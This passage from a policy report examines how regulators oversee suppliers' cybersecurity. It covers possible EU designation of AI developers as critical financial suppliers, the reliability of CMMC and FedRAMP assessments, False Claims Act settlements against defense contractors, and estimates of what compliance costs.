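That may change. Business Quarter reported that officials in Paris called a change likely on December 2, 2026, but gave no timetable and announced no designation. It also reported that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said there that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) said more cautiously that such a change could happen eventually.

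An AI company might welcome oversight because it could reassure banks, and because answering one team of examiners is easier than answering hundreds of customers' auditors. The company could apply under the voluntary procedure without waiting for the authorities to choose it.

Whether a frontier AI developer would qualify as a critical supplier depends on how banks use its models. An outage could interrupt a critical function if a bank uses the model to detect fraud or assess loans, but would only be an inconvenience if the bank uses it to draft emails. Replacing the model may also take time, since the bank would have to test the new one and perhaps rebuild the systems around it.

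Many banks also get AI through another company's software. Ten software suppliers could all use the same developer's model, and a bank's list of direct contracts might not show this. Under Article 31, the authorities count indirect dependence, but they can measure it only if it appears in the registers. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that in November 2026 the ECB recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare alternatives. Better maps would give the authorities better grounds for deciding whether to designate an AI developer.

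Until the three European supervisory authorities designate an AI developer as a critical supplier, they have to work through its customers. In August 2026, following a July Commission action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the authorities called for stronger governance and resilience against the cyber risks of advanced AI models, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported. Their statement placed no new legal duties on AI developers, according to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), but it indicated what regulators would expect of the banks and insurers that buy from them. A developer that wants those customers may therefore face new security demands in its next contract negotiation, well before it comes under direct EU supervision.

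## How reliable the assessments have been

A company can pass a CMMC or FedRAMP assessment and still be easy to break into. The baseline may not include the control that would have stopped the attacker, the assessor may have marked a control as met when it wasn't, or the attacker may come in through a system outside the assessment boundary. The fix depends on the cause. A missing control requires a better baseline, a control wrongly marked as met requires better assessors, and an unexamined system requires a wider boundary.

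Nearly all the evidence comes from the two American programs, because DORA issues no certificates and its direct oversight is new.

### Suppliers choose and pay their assessors

In both CMMC and FedRAMP, the company normally picks its assessor and pays the fee. An assessor who fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient firm, while one who wrongly passes a client may lose its accreditation, but only if someone finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being strict with a client costs an assessment firm an average of $50,000 in future business, and that its accreditation is worth $5 million. The firm then makes more money by being lenient, unless leniency carries at least a 1% chance of losing the accreditation. Professional pride and the fear of lawsuits also keep assessors honest, but with these numbers even occasional government re-checks could make a difference.

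FedRAMP has long known that assessors may leave problems out of their official reports. According to Dudley and Burke's ProPublica investigation, it encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or report officially. People who had worked with the program said this exposed weaknesses the government might otherwise have missed, but admitted that it undermined the idea of an independent assessment. GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, denies that the system creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and says they should report problems as formal findings.

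CMMC faced a similar complaint about the Cyber AB. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reported that some of the companies that would seek accreditation from the Cyber AB had helped fund it.

### The audit of CMMC's assessors

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined how assessment firms obtained their authorization. Auditors reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. They were satisfied with the checks on ten of the 12 requirements that each firm had to meet.

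The remaining two concerned conduct and staff. For two firms, the Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file, possibly because it had lost the documents when it changed computer systems. The code requires assessors to avoid conflicts of interest, and without a signed copy the Cyber AB could not withdraw a firm's authorization for breaking it. For four firms, the Cyber AB had not confirmed that the person in charge of quality control was certified. It checked that assessors were on a firm's staff by asking for their business email addresses, but an address can keep working after an employee leaves, and it doesn't show what job the person does.

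The auditors also accompanied government assessors who were examining three candidate firms against the 110 requirements of Level 2. Their only disagreements with the assessors, at two of the firms, were about the requirement to disable accounts that go unused for a set period. One firm had never set a period, but the assessors passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a procedure for individual accounts but not for shared ones. The auditors believed that both firms should have failed, because candidates had to meet every requirement. The agency in charge of the assessments conceded the first case but disputed the second, saying that the firm's cloud system did not allow shared accounts.

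Government employees with no fee at stake therefore wrongly marked at least one control as met. They made only one or two errors in 330 judgments, but they knew that auditors were watching, and three firms are too few to tell us much about the rest. Neither error seems especially dangerous, but each decided whether a firm passed.

The auditors blamed the department's chief information officer for having no process to check the authorizations. The officer planned to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the Cyber AB did not have to meet that standard until December 2026 at the earliest. The department later said every firm would need a new authorization before assessing contractors under the final rules. The government assessors also agreed to review a quarter of their assessments of candidate firms from the previous two years.

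This audit tested whether the assessment firms were qualified, but not whether they reached the right results at contractors. GAO's March 2026 review did not test that either. It covered help for small companies, training for purchasing staff, the Cyber AB's preparations and the department's planning. As a result, neither shows how often CMMC certificates are wrong.

### Government re-checks of contractors

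The evidence on contractors that attest to their own compliance is much stronger. For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or who held no CUI on their own networks. The remaining nine all had deficiencies. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, so the result can't be generalized to the other contractors.

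The ten research contractors that failed the inspector general's later review had missed some basic security measures. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords. Five had no automated controls on removable media such as USB drives, two left workstation hard drives unencrypted, and one had no incident response plan. The baseline already required all of these measures, but the department's contracting officers had not verified that the contractors followed it.

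The Pentagon's own assessment center has examined many more companies. It began these reviews in 2019, before CMMC took effect. Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions* quotes John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the center, as saying that only 25% of about 300 contractors met all 110 requirements. Ellis said that companies' self-reported scores were "very, very, very high."

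That 25% doesn't mean the other companies were wide open to attack, because missing a single requirement was enough to put a company among the 75%. If a company had a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, and each were independent of the others, its chance of meeting all of them would be:

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 33%

A careful company could therefore easily fall short, but some contractors were much further off. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024, near the bottom of the scale. LOGZONE settled the resulting case without a finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

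Contractors now seem less sure of their own scores. In surveys by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the share with high confidence in their self-assessments fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Their average score rose to 51 in 2026, still well below the 88 needed for conditional status. Rising scores and falling confidence might mean that companies have begun to examine their own systems more closely. But in other survey results reported by MeriTalk, 96% of respondents were confident that their score would survive a review, although only 60% had a current score on file.

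Paid assessors do fail some of their clients. According to MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt. That is well above the government's 25% pass rate, but the difference could reflect better preparation as much as leniency. Nearly all these contractors had hired outside help, and companies that sought certificates early were probably better prepared than most.

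### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

FedRAMP had authorized the version of Microsoft's government cloud that attackers got into in 2023, according to ProPublica. In May and June of that year, the attackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, linked the group, known as Storm-0558, to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

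The attackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to produce the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. Anyone who holds such a key can pose as any user it covers. Microsoft created this one in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. The key should not have worked on business or government mailboxes, but a second flaw, in Microsoft's authentication system, allowed it to open practically any mailbox in the company's Exchange Online service.

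The assessment boundary is one likely weak point. An assessor who examined only the government email service would have had no reason to look at how Microsoft stored old consumer keys. The board also criticized Microsoft for letting an employee's laptop from a newly acquired company connect to the corporate network in 2021 without detecting that the laptop was compromised. An acquisition can add thousands of unassessed machines to a network that has already passed its assessment.

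The baseline probably had gaps too. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and the board urged the government to update FedRAMP and the standards behind it. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it had paid for a premium license that included a log of access to its mailboxes. Customers on cheaper plans could not see such logs. The board wanted cloud companies to provide them as standard, at no extra charge.

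It is harder to show that an assessor marked a control wrongly. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that it should have rejected, so an access control was not working, but an ordinary assessment might not test whether a consumer token could open a government mailbox. Microsoft still did not know in March 2024 how the attackers had obtained the key, so it is also impossible to say which control would have prevented the theft.

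The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." It recommended changing the baseline and letting the government order a special review of a FedRAMP-authorized service after a serious incident, without waiting for the next scheduled assessment.

### The approval of GCC High

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and it then went to FedRAMP for final review. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between its servers and where the company encrypted it. They started with email alone, and one of them told ProPublica that they never moved on to the other services. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft that it would have to start again.

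Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected. FedRAMP's new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of the many services. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, on condition of continued government oversight, and warned agencies of unknown risks in an attached report. Several agencies had adopted the product during the long review, and the team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect them.

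Two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, worked on GCC High for Microsoft. A former reviewer said both admitted to FedRAMP in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed. Kratos still recommended the product. It denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine, and says Microsoft supplied every diagram the rules required. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

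Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that no standard existed for the diagrams. The lack of a standard may explain some of the delay, but members of the FedRAMP team say Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

The encryption problem comes closest to a control wrongly marked as met. FedRAMP required Microsoft to encrypt data in transit, and Kratos had recommended the product, but government reviewers could not confirm that the encryption worked throughout. It may have worked, but FedRAMP failed by approving the product without knowing whether it did.

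A different problem emerged in 2025, when ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department's own rules barred foreigners from such work without a waiver, but the written security plan it had received from Microsoft did not mention the foreign engineers. Microsoft, which has since stopped the practice, says it told department officials about it before 2020. If FedRAMP's baseline did not include the department's ban, an assessor could have judged every baseline control correctly and still missed the problem.

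The Justice Department, like the assessor, had an interest in approval, because it had already deployed GCC High and removing it would have been expensive. The department's chief information officer, who had approved the product, sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP at a meeting in December 2023. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the two events were unconnected. Changing who pays the assessor would not remove this pressure to approve, which grows as more agencies depend on a product still under review.

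### Whether certified companies are more secure

The best argument for assessments is that many of the failures were basic. An outsider does not need unusual skill to discover that a company lacks multifactor authentication or an incident plan. Re-checks can also lead to repairs. Ellis told Federal News Network that one company's score had risen from around −200 to the positive mid-double digits within a few years. He was defending his own program, but a company told it has failed dozens of requirements at least knows where to start fixing them.

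The intrusion at Microsoft is weaker evidence against audits than it may appear, because large cloud companies are attacked far more often than most companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a certified company faces 1,000 serious attempts a year and stops 99.5% of them, while an uncertified one faces 50 and stops 96%. The certified company would look worse if we counted only breaches, with five to the other's two, even though each attempt against it is one-eighth as likely to succeed.

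Tests that use known flaws avoid this difficulty. Mitch and colleagues cite a study that found that the payment card industry's security scanners missed such flaws. A check can therefore give a false pass even when the rules are sound and it examines the right system. The automated checks in FedRAMP 20x could fail in the same way.

The finding that weak verification leaves more gaps supports outside checking. But a company can adopt security measures and still fail to withstand an attack, and the public data were not enough to determine which regimes produce the best security. A fairer comparison, which none of the three regimes requires, would have the same skilled testers attack a random sample of certified and uncertified companies of similar size.

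## Penalties and prosecutions: the enforcement record

A supplier that fails an assessment usually gets time to fix the problem. CMMC gives a contractor with a high enough score 180 days to close its gaps. According to Mitch and colleagues, FedRAMP can require a cloud provider to carry out a repair plan to stay in good standing, and can suspend or rescind its authorization if it falls out of compliance. For American suppliers, the largest payments come under the False Claims Act, a fraud law separate from both programs that the Justice Department now uses against contractors that misstate their security.

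### Lost contracts and revoked authorizations

A company can't win a defense contract without the CMMC status that the contract requires. If a contractor neglects the NIST requirements, the contracting officer can withhold payments, decline to extend the contract or terminate it. An agency can also debar the company from new contracts across the federal government, normally for up to three years. Debarment could ruin a company that sells only to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would also lose a supplier.

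FedRAMP has a similar problem when agencies already depend on a service. Revoking the service's authorization would force agencies to move their systems or justify keeping them there. The reviewers of Microsoft's GCC High faced this difficulty before they had authorized the product. The number of services that have left FedRAMP does not measure how often it punishes weak security, because some companies leave over disappointing government sales and others may miss the deadlines in the new rules.

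Direct oversight under DORA has lasted less than a year, which is too short to show how willing the overseers are to impose the daily penalty on a large technology company.

Taking away a privilege works best on companies that can't do without it. Mitch and colleagues contrast nuclear operators, which can't run a plant without a license, with contractors that can give up classified work if the security rules become too burdensome.

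### How the False Claims Act applies to security promises

Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly submits, or causes someone else to submit, a false claim for payment. Contractors' invoices rarely state that their networks are secure, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a claim can be fraudulent if it describes the goods or services and misleadingly omits that the company broke an important requirement. A score in the Pentagon's database, or a company official's yearly affirmation of compliance, gives the government a more direct statement to challenge.

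The company is liable only if it knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat it. Misreading one of the 110 requirements in good faith is therefore a defense, but a manager who enters a score without checking anything probably has none.

The falsehood must also be material, which the Act defines as "having a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing," the payment. *Escobar* made this harder to prove. If the government regularly pays a type of claim in full while knowing that suppliers are breaking a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. This is a problem for the Pentagon, which has kept buying even though its own auditors have reported widespread noncompliance since 2019. The government can reply that it knew of noncompliance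 among contractors in general, but not by the one it is suing.

The jet propulsion company Aerojet Rocketdyne defended itself against a fraud case by arguing that it had told the government about its cybersecurity shortcomings. In 2019 a federal judge let the case continue because the whistleblower alleged that the company had not disclosed their full extent. Aerojet later settled, as many companies do, so courts have had few chances to decide how much disclosure is enough to defeat a fraud claim.

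A company that loses in court can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim:

amount owed = 3 × loss + number of false claims × penalty per claim

In 2025 the penalty for each false claim ranged from about $14,300 to $28,600. A contractor that sends a false invoice every month for five years submits 60 claims, so the penalties alone would total at least $858,000. The government's loss is harder to measure, since the Navy may have received exactly the parts it ordered. The government can argue that it also paid for careful handling of its information and didn't get it.

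Companies that settle usually pay less than triple damages. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over alleged failures to meet the NIST requirements between April 2020 and December 2023. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), $972,628 of that was restitution, so the total was 2.1 times the restitution, whereas triple would have been about $2.9 million before any penalties. Honeywell also had to pay $350,000 toward the whistleblower's legal costs, and it may not charge any of these expenses to the government through its contracts.

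Whistleblowers matter because the Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the government's recovery, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The share is normally no more than 25% if the department takes over the case, and at least 25% if the whistleblower pursues it alone.

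The seal gives investigators time to collect evidence, but the company may not learn of the complaint for months or years. A former Honeywell employee sued in March 2022, and the government alleged that the violations continued for another 21 months.

### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a software developer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. Unlike Honeywell, which settled without admitting liability, MORSECORP accepted responsibility for a detailed list of facts, which the Justice Department published in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) gives the date of the whistleblower's suit.

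| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 out of 110 |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells the company that its score is −142 |
| January 2023 | The company's head of security files a whistleblower suit |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about its security practices |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP updates its score in the Pentagon's database |
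| March 2025 | The Justice Department announces the $4.6 million settlement |

A difference of 246 points is too large to blame on a few disputed judgments. A company that scores 104 has lost six of a possible 313 points, while one that scores −142 has lost 252.

MORSECORP also admitted that until September 2022 it used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. It admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, and that before February 2023 it had not fully put in place some controls whose absence could let an attacker exploit the network or remove defense information.

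The consultant gave MORSECORP a different figure in July 2022, which made it much harder for the company to claim that it had misunderstood the scoring in January 2021. MORSECORP left the old score in the database for 11 months and corrected it only after the subpoena. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to reevaluate and promptly update its score after an outside assessment came out lower.

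The case gives other contractors that expect bad results a reason not to hire an honest consultant, who may find something they have to report. But deliberately avoiding the truth also counts as knowledge under the Act, so a company that suspects a problem gains little legal protection from staying ignorant.

The head of security received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

### Other settlements since 2022

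The Justice Department announced an initiative against cybersecurity fraud in 2021. MORSECORP was the initiative's ninth settlement, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and only the third to focus on the NIST requirements that CMMC later adopted. The other main cases follow, with the conduct described as the government or the whistleblower alleged it.

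| Supplier | Date | Sum | Alleged conduct | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misled the government about its compliance on Pentagon and NASA contracts | Former employee |
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to meet requirements on 15 Pentagon and NASA contracts and subcontracts | Former technology chief of a university laboratory |
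| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Failed to meet requirements on 29 contracts and subcontracts, 2015–2021 | Former director of engineering |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities | Former director |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Failed to meet requirements on Air Force and defense research contracts | Two members of the university's cybersecurity team |
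| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Failed to meet requirements on two Navy contracts | Government assessors |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Failed to meet requirements on internal networks | Former employee |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in an inadequately protected cloud and lacked required security plans | Former director of cybersecurity |
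| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | Failed to meet requirements on contracts for building products and services, 2018–2025 | Former employee |

Together with MORSECORP, these companies and universities agreed to pay about $54 million over more than four years. Insiders raised nine of the ten cases. Several had worked in security or engineering, where they could compare what their employer told the government with what it did.

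According to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022), the whistleblower alleged that Aerojet had duly reported state-sponsored hacking attempts but left out that the systems under attack did not meet the government's minimum requirements. An official reading the incident reports could have missed this shortfall and concluded that Aerojet was being open about its security.

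Aerojet's whistleblower received about 29% of the settlement, or $2.6 million according to Compliance Week. More recent shares have been smaller. Raytheon's whistleblower received 18%, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The former Johnson Controls employee was due $850,000, or 17%, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026). Even so, $850,000 is a strong incentive to report an employer, and a whistleblower may need it to offset the damage to their career.

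The ILC Dover settlement is the largest of these. *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (Whistleblower Law Collaborative, 2026) calls it a record for a case of this kind. The firm represented the whistleblower, who is due $2.35 million. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, calls it one of the bigger settlements. The alleged violations lasted from 2018 to 2024. Ingersoll Rand bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and says it had fixed the problems by October. If a new owner could fix them in about four months, they probably persisted more because they weren't a priority than because they were technically difficult.

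A company can also have to pay for conduct that predates its ownership. According to the Justice Department, Raytheon's alleged failures ended in 2021, and its parent company, RTX, sold the business that became part of Nightwing in March 2024. Nightwing still joined Raytheon's settlement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) concluded that buyers should investigate a company's False Claims Act exposure before acquiring it. Investors can face liability too. The private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners and the defense contractor Aero Turbine agreed to pay a combined $1.75 million, and the Justice Department gave both credit for cooperating.

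Subcontractors can face enforcement even when another company bills the government. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company that supplied parts to larger defense contractors, paid $421,234 over allegations that it failed to adequately protect drawings of those parts and so caused false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

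### Criminal charges

A civil settlement doesn't rule out prosecution. Honeywell's agreement expressly preserved the government's right to bring criminal charges, pursue individuals or debar the company. Prosecutors in a fraud case must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, which is much harder than showing that a company recklessly entered the wrong score.

Some alleged misstatements about cybersecurity have led to criminal enforcement, as the law firm Parker Poe noted in *DOJ Cybersecurity Settlement Highlights Continued FCA Enforcement Risk for Government Contractors* (2026). In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Washington indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor on charges of wire fraud, major fraud against the United States and obstruction of federal audits. Prosecutors alleged that the manager falsely claimed that a cloud platform used by the Army and other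 agencies met FedRAMP's high baseline and Pentagon requirements, and hid the platform's weaknesses from outside assessors.

The obstruction charges address deception that better training for assessors can't prevent. An assessor relies on the company for documents, demonstrations and access to its systems, and a determined employee can make all of them misleading. That employee personally faces the threat of prison, whereas the company's shareholders would bear the cost of a civil settlement.

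### Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

A penalty can deter neglect only if companies expect it to cost more than they save. Suppose that a company saves an amount S by neglecting security and has to pay m times S if the government catches it. Neglect is then profitable on average unless the probability of being caught, p, is high enough:

p > 1 ÷ m

At Honeywell's multiple of 2.1, the company would need to expect at least a 48% chance of being caught for the penalty to deter it. With full triple damages, that falls to 33%. These figures rest on the rough assumption that the restitution equals the amount the company saved. They also leave out legal fees, lost customers and the risk of debarment, which would all strengthen the deterrent.

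The actual chance of being caught appears to be far below 33%. The Pentagon's center assessed some 300 contractors, and only about a quarter met all 110 requirements. The Justice Department's initiative had produced nine settlements by April 2025. These figures don't give a detection rate, because most of the more than 200 contractors that fell short may not have lied, and some investigations stay sealed for years. But a manager who looked at the figures would have little reason to expect a lawsuit.

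The sums are also tiny for the largest suppliers. RTX had about $80 billion in sales in 2024, or roughly $9 million an hour, so the whole Raytheon and Nightwing settlement came to less than an hour of its revenue. A payment of several million dollars is much more serious for a small firm such as MORSECORP. This is odd, since large contractors usually hold more sensitive information and can more easily afford to protect it.

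The False Claims Act also lets a court reduce damages from triple to double if a company promptly reports its violation and cooperates. Verizon paid $4,091,317 over a service it sold to agencies and received credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *Cooperating Federal Contractor Resolves Liability for Alleged False Claims*. Such leniency weakens deterrence somewhat, but it helps the government learn about problems it might never have found.

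### Liability for what a company says

The Act punishes false claims, so a company can be liable for a false certification without suffering a breach, as SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* points out. But a company that loses secrets to a foreign intelligence service owes nothing under the Act if it described its security truthfully and met its contracts' requirements.

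Two contractors could therefore have the same poor security and face very different consequences. One reports a score of −142 and loses the contract to a competitor, while the other reports 104, wins the contract and risks a fraud case years later. Purchasing officers need honest reports to avoid risky suppliers. But reporting honestly doesn't make the first contractor's network any more secure, and that network may still hold information from earlier contracts.

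The suspension of CMMC's outside audits in July 2026 made this form of liability more important. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension did not reduce the risk of False Claims Act cases over inaccurate self-assessments and may have increased it. With fewer outside assessors checking companies' statements, detection depends even more on whistleblowers.

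According to Starks, lawyers who advise contractors say a proposal to extend CUI protections beyond the Pentagon's suppliers could expose more companies to such cases.

### Whether the restraint is deliberate

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators use penalties sparingly, mainly to get companies to fix problems. In most of the regimes they studied, regulators seemed to reserve punishment for serious, repeated or willfully negligent violations. Companies that didn't meet the health privacy rules, the chemical plant rules or FedRAMP requirements often had to follow corrective plans with specific steps and deadlines. On this view, a low number of penalties may be a sign that the threat of punishment is getting companies to comply.

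There are good reasons for this restraint. A company that expects a fine for every weakness will hide its weaknesses, and an inspector known for punishing people will get less cooperation. Repair plans also improve security directly, while a fine only takes money the company may need for security.

This explanation fits CMMC's 180-day grace period and FedRAMP's corrective action plans much better than the False Claims Act cases. If the threat alone were enough, MORSECORP should have corrected its score soon after the consultant's report, but it waited until the government demanded documents. ILC's alleged violations lasted about six years. These cases are a biased sample, because companies that quietly fixed their problems would not appear among them. Still, the low pass rate among assessed contractors suggests many others felt little urgency.

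A regulator can show restraint only toward violations it knows about. In nine of the ten main settlements, the government acted on information from an insider, and a company whose engineers stayed silent would probably have paid nothing. Government assessors uncovered the LOGZONE case themselves, but they examined the company more than two years after it had reported its score.

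## What compliance costs and which suppliers leave

Few suppliers face a penalty, but every company that wants the work has to pay to build the controls and then to prove to someone else that it has them. The controls may also slow work afterwards, as employees wait for access or do without software they used to install themselves. Cost estimates for CMMC differ widely, largely because they include different parts of this burden.

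### What the Pentagon counted

The Defense Department published cost estimates with its CMMC rule in the Federal Register (2024). For Levels 1 and 2, it counted only the cost of proving compliance. It left out the cost of the controls because older purchasing rules already required them, so contractors should have paid for them by then. For Level 3, it also counted the engineering work, because no earlier rule had imposed that level's 24 additional requirements.

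The Level 2 figures below come from CSIS and GAO. The Level 3 figures come from the proposed version of the rule, which DefenseScoop reported.

| Estimated cost | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 outside assessment | About $102,000 | About $118,000 |
| Level 3 engineering, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 engineering, each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

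About $31,000 of the small company's $102,000 goes to the assessment firm. The rest covers the company's own preparation, documentation and time, so free assessments would have cut the cost by less than a third. The department also assumed that every company passes on its first attempt.

An estimate of what a new rule adds can reasonably leave out the cost of controls that were already required. But most of the contractors that government assessors examined had not fully complied, and a real check would make those companies pay for work they had put off for years. A company deciding whether to stay in defense work compares the total cost of compliance with its profits, regardless of which regulation imposes the cost.

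### Where the $7 billion figure came from

DefenseScoop reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon official who suspended Phase II, got her figure for the cost to smaller businesses, more than $7 billion a year, from the Small Business Administration (SBA). The report does not include the calculation behind it.

In its own estimates, announced the same day, SBA (2026) said a small firm could pay about $593,800 per certification if it needs an outside assessment, or about $388,600 if it assesses itself. SBA also said Phase II would have affected more than 120,000 small businesses. It gave no yearly total and did not explain its method.

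These numbers don't lead to $7 billion in any obvious way. If all 120,000 companies paid $593,800, the total would be about $71 billion, or $24 billion a year over the three years a certificate lasts. Spreading that total over ten years gives $7.1 billion a year. Counting only the $205,200 difference between SBA's two estimates gives $8.2 billion a year over three years. The reported figure could therefore be the entire cost of compliance or just the cost of bringing in outsiders, and the suspension could remove only the second.

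The number of companies is uncertain too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Congress, DOD Can Help Small Businesses Meet New Cyber Rules* cites Pentagon figures showing that just over 56,000 small businesses would eventually need an outside assessment, less than half of SBA's total.

The Pentagon's estimate for the whole 2024 rule was $4.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year, according to GAO. It included large companies and the government's own costs, but not the controls at Levels 1 and 2. A much larger number, $42.26 billion, appeared in a White House deregulation agenda in March 2025, as the law firm Wiley recalls in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026). This is probably the same estimate in another form. The Pentagon calculated costs over 20 years, and at its 7% discount rate, $4 billion a year for that long is worth about $42 billion today:

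4 × (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 42

SBA and the Pentagon also disagree about the cost of the assessment, which both counted. SBA puts the extra cost of using an outside assessor at $205,200, twice what the Pentagon expected a small company to spend on the whole assessment. Good data on actual spending would help settle this, but in March 2026, four months before the suspension, officials were still asking small firms how much certification had cost them, at a meeting announced in SBA Office of Advocacy's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program Small Business Impacts* (2026).

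### Paperwork and slower work

*Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), published by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, includes contractors' accounts of their compliance costs. One small business said it might have to describe a single safeguard in its security plan, policies, procedures, evidence indexes and assessment workbooks, and update them all when a software vendor renamed a setting. It estimated that the continuing work took a substantial part of a full-time job, or more, not counting consultants. A small manufacturer called the outside assessment its largest cost with the least direct return, because the controls were already in place before the assessor arrived.

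Universities similarly complain that managing and documenting compliance often costs them more than the security measures, according to Cummings (2026) in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. But CSIS warns that fixing a deficient network can cost more than the assessment. Both can be true, since a university with a well-run network has mostly paperwork left to do, while a workshop that lacks the required systems has to buy them first.

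The slowdown afterwards is the hardest part to measure, and the Pentagon's cost categories don't include it. A healthcare company told the Coalition that moving sensitive data to a separate network could delay clinical systems and put patients at risk. It added that medical device makers generally don't support the encryption the government requires, and that modifying the devices could void their regulatory approval. Another member complained about limits on which software employees could install.

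These accounts are anonymous, and the Pentagon had asked companies to name their most prohibitive costs and burdens. They can show how compliance slows work, but not how many companies it slows or by how much.

### How many suppliers have left

The published evidence is weaker than the Department of War suggested when it said that data, including SBA's, had "confirmed" that CMMC was driving companies out of defense work. SBA's announcement says the pressures it describes caused many firms to "leave or consider leaving", but it gives no number for either group. SBA heard from firms on a tour of manufacturers and through a hotline for complaints about red tape, whose callers are not a representative sample of suppliers.

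GAO was more cautious in March, saying that small businesses may decide not to participate because of the cost, and it listed this among the risks the Pentagon had not systematically assessed. Phase II had not begun, so any company that had already left over mandatory outside assessment must have done so in anticipation, or because a customer or program office had demanded a certificate early. A better test would compare companies that hold CUI with similar companies that don't, and count how many in each group stopped bidding after the 2024 rule.

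Still, some small suppliers would very likely leave. A company breaks even on compliance when:

yearly defense sales = yearly compliance cost ÷ profit margin

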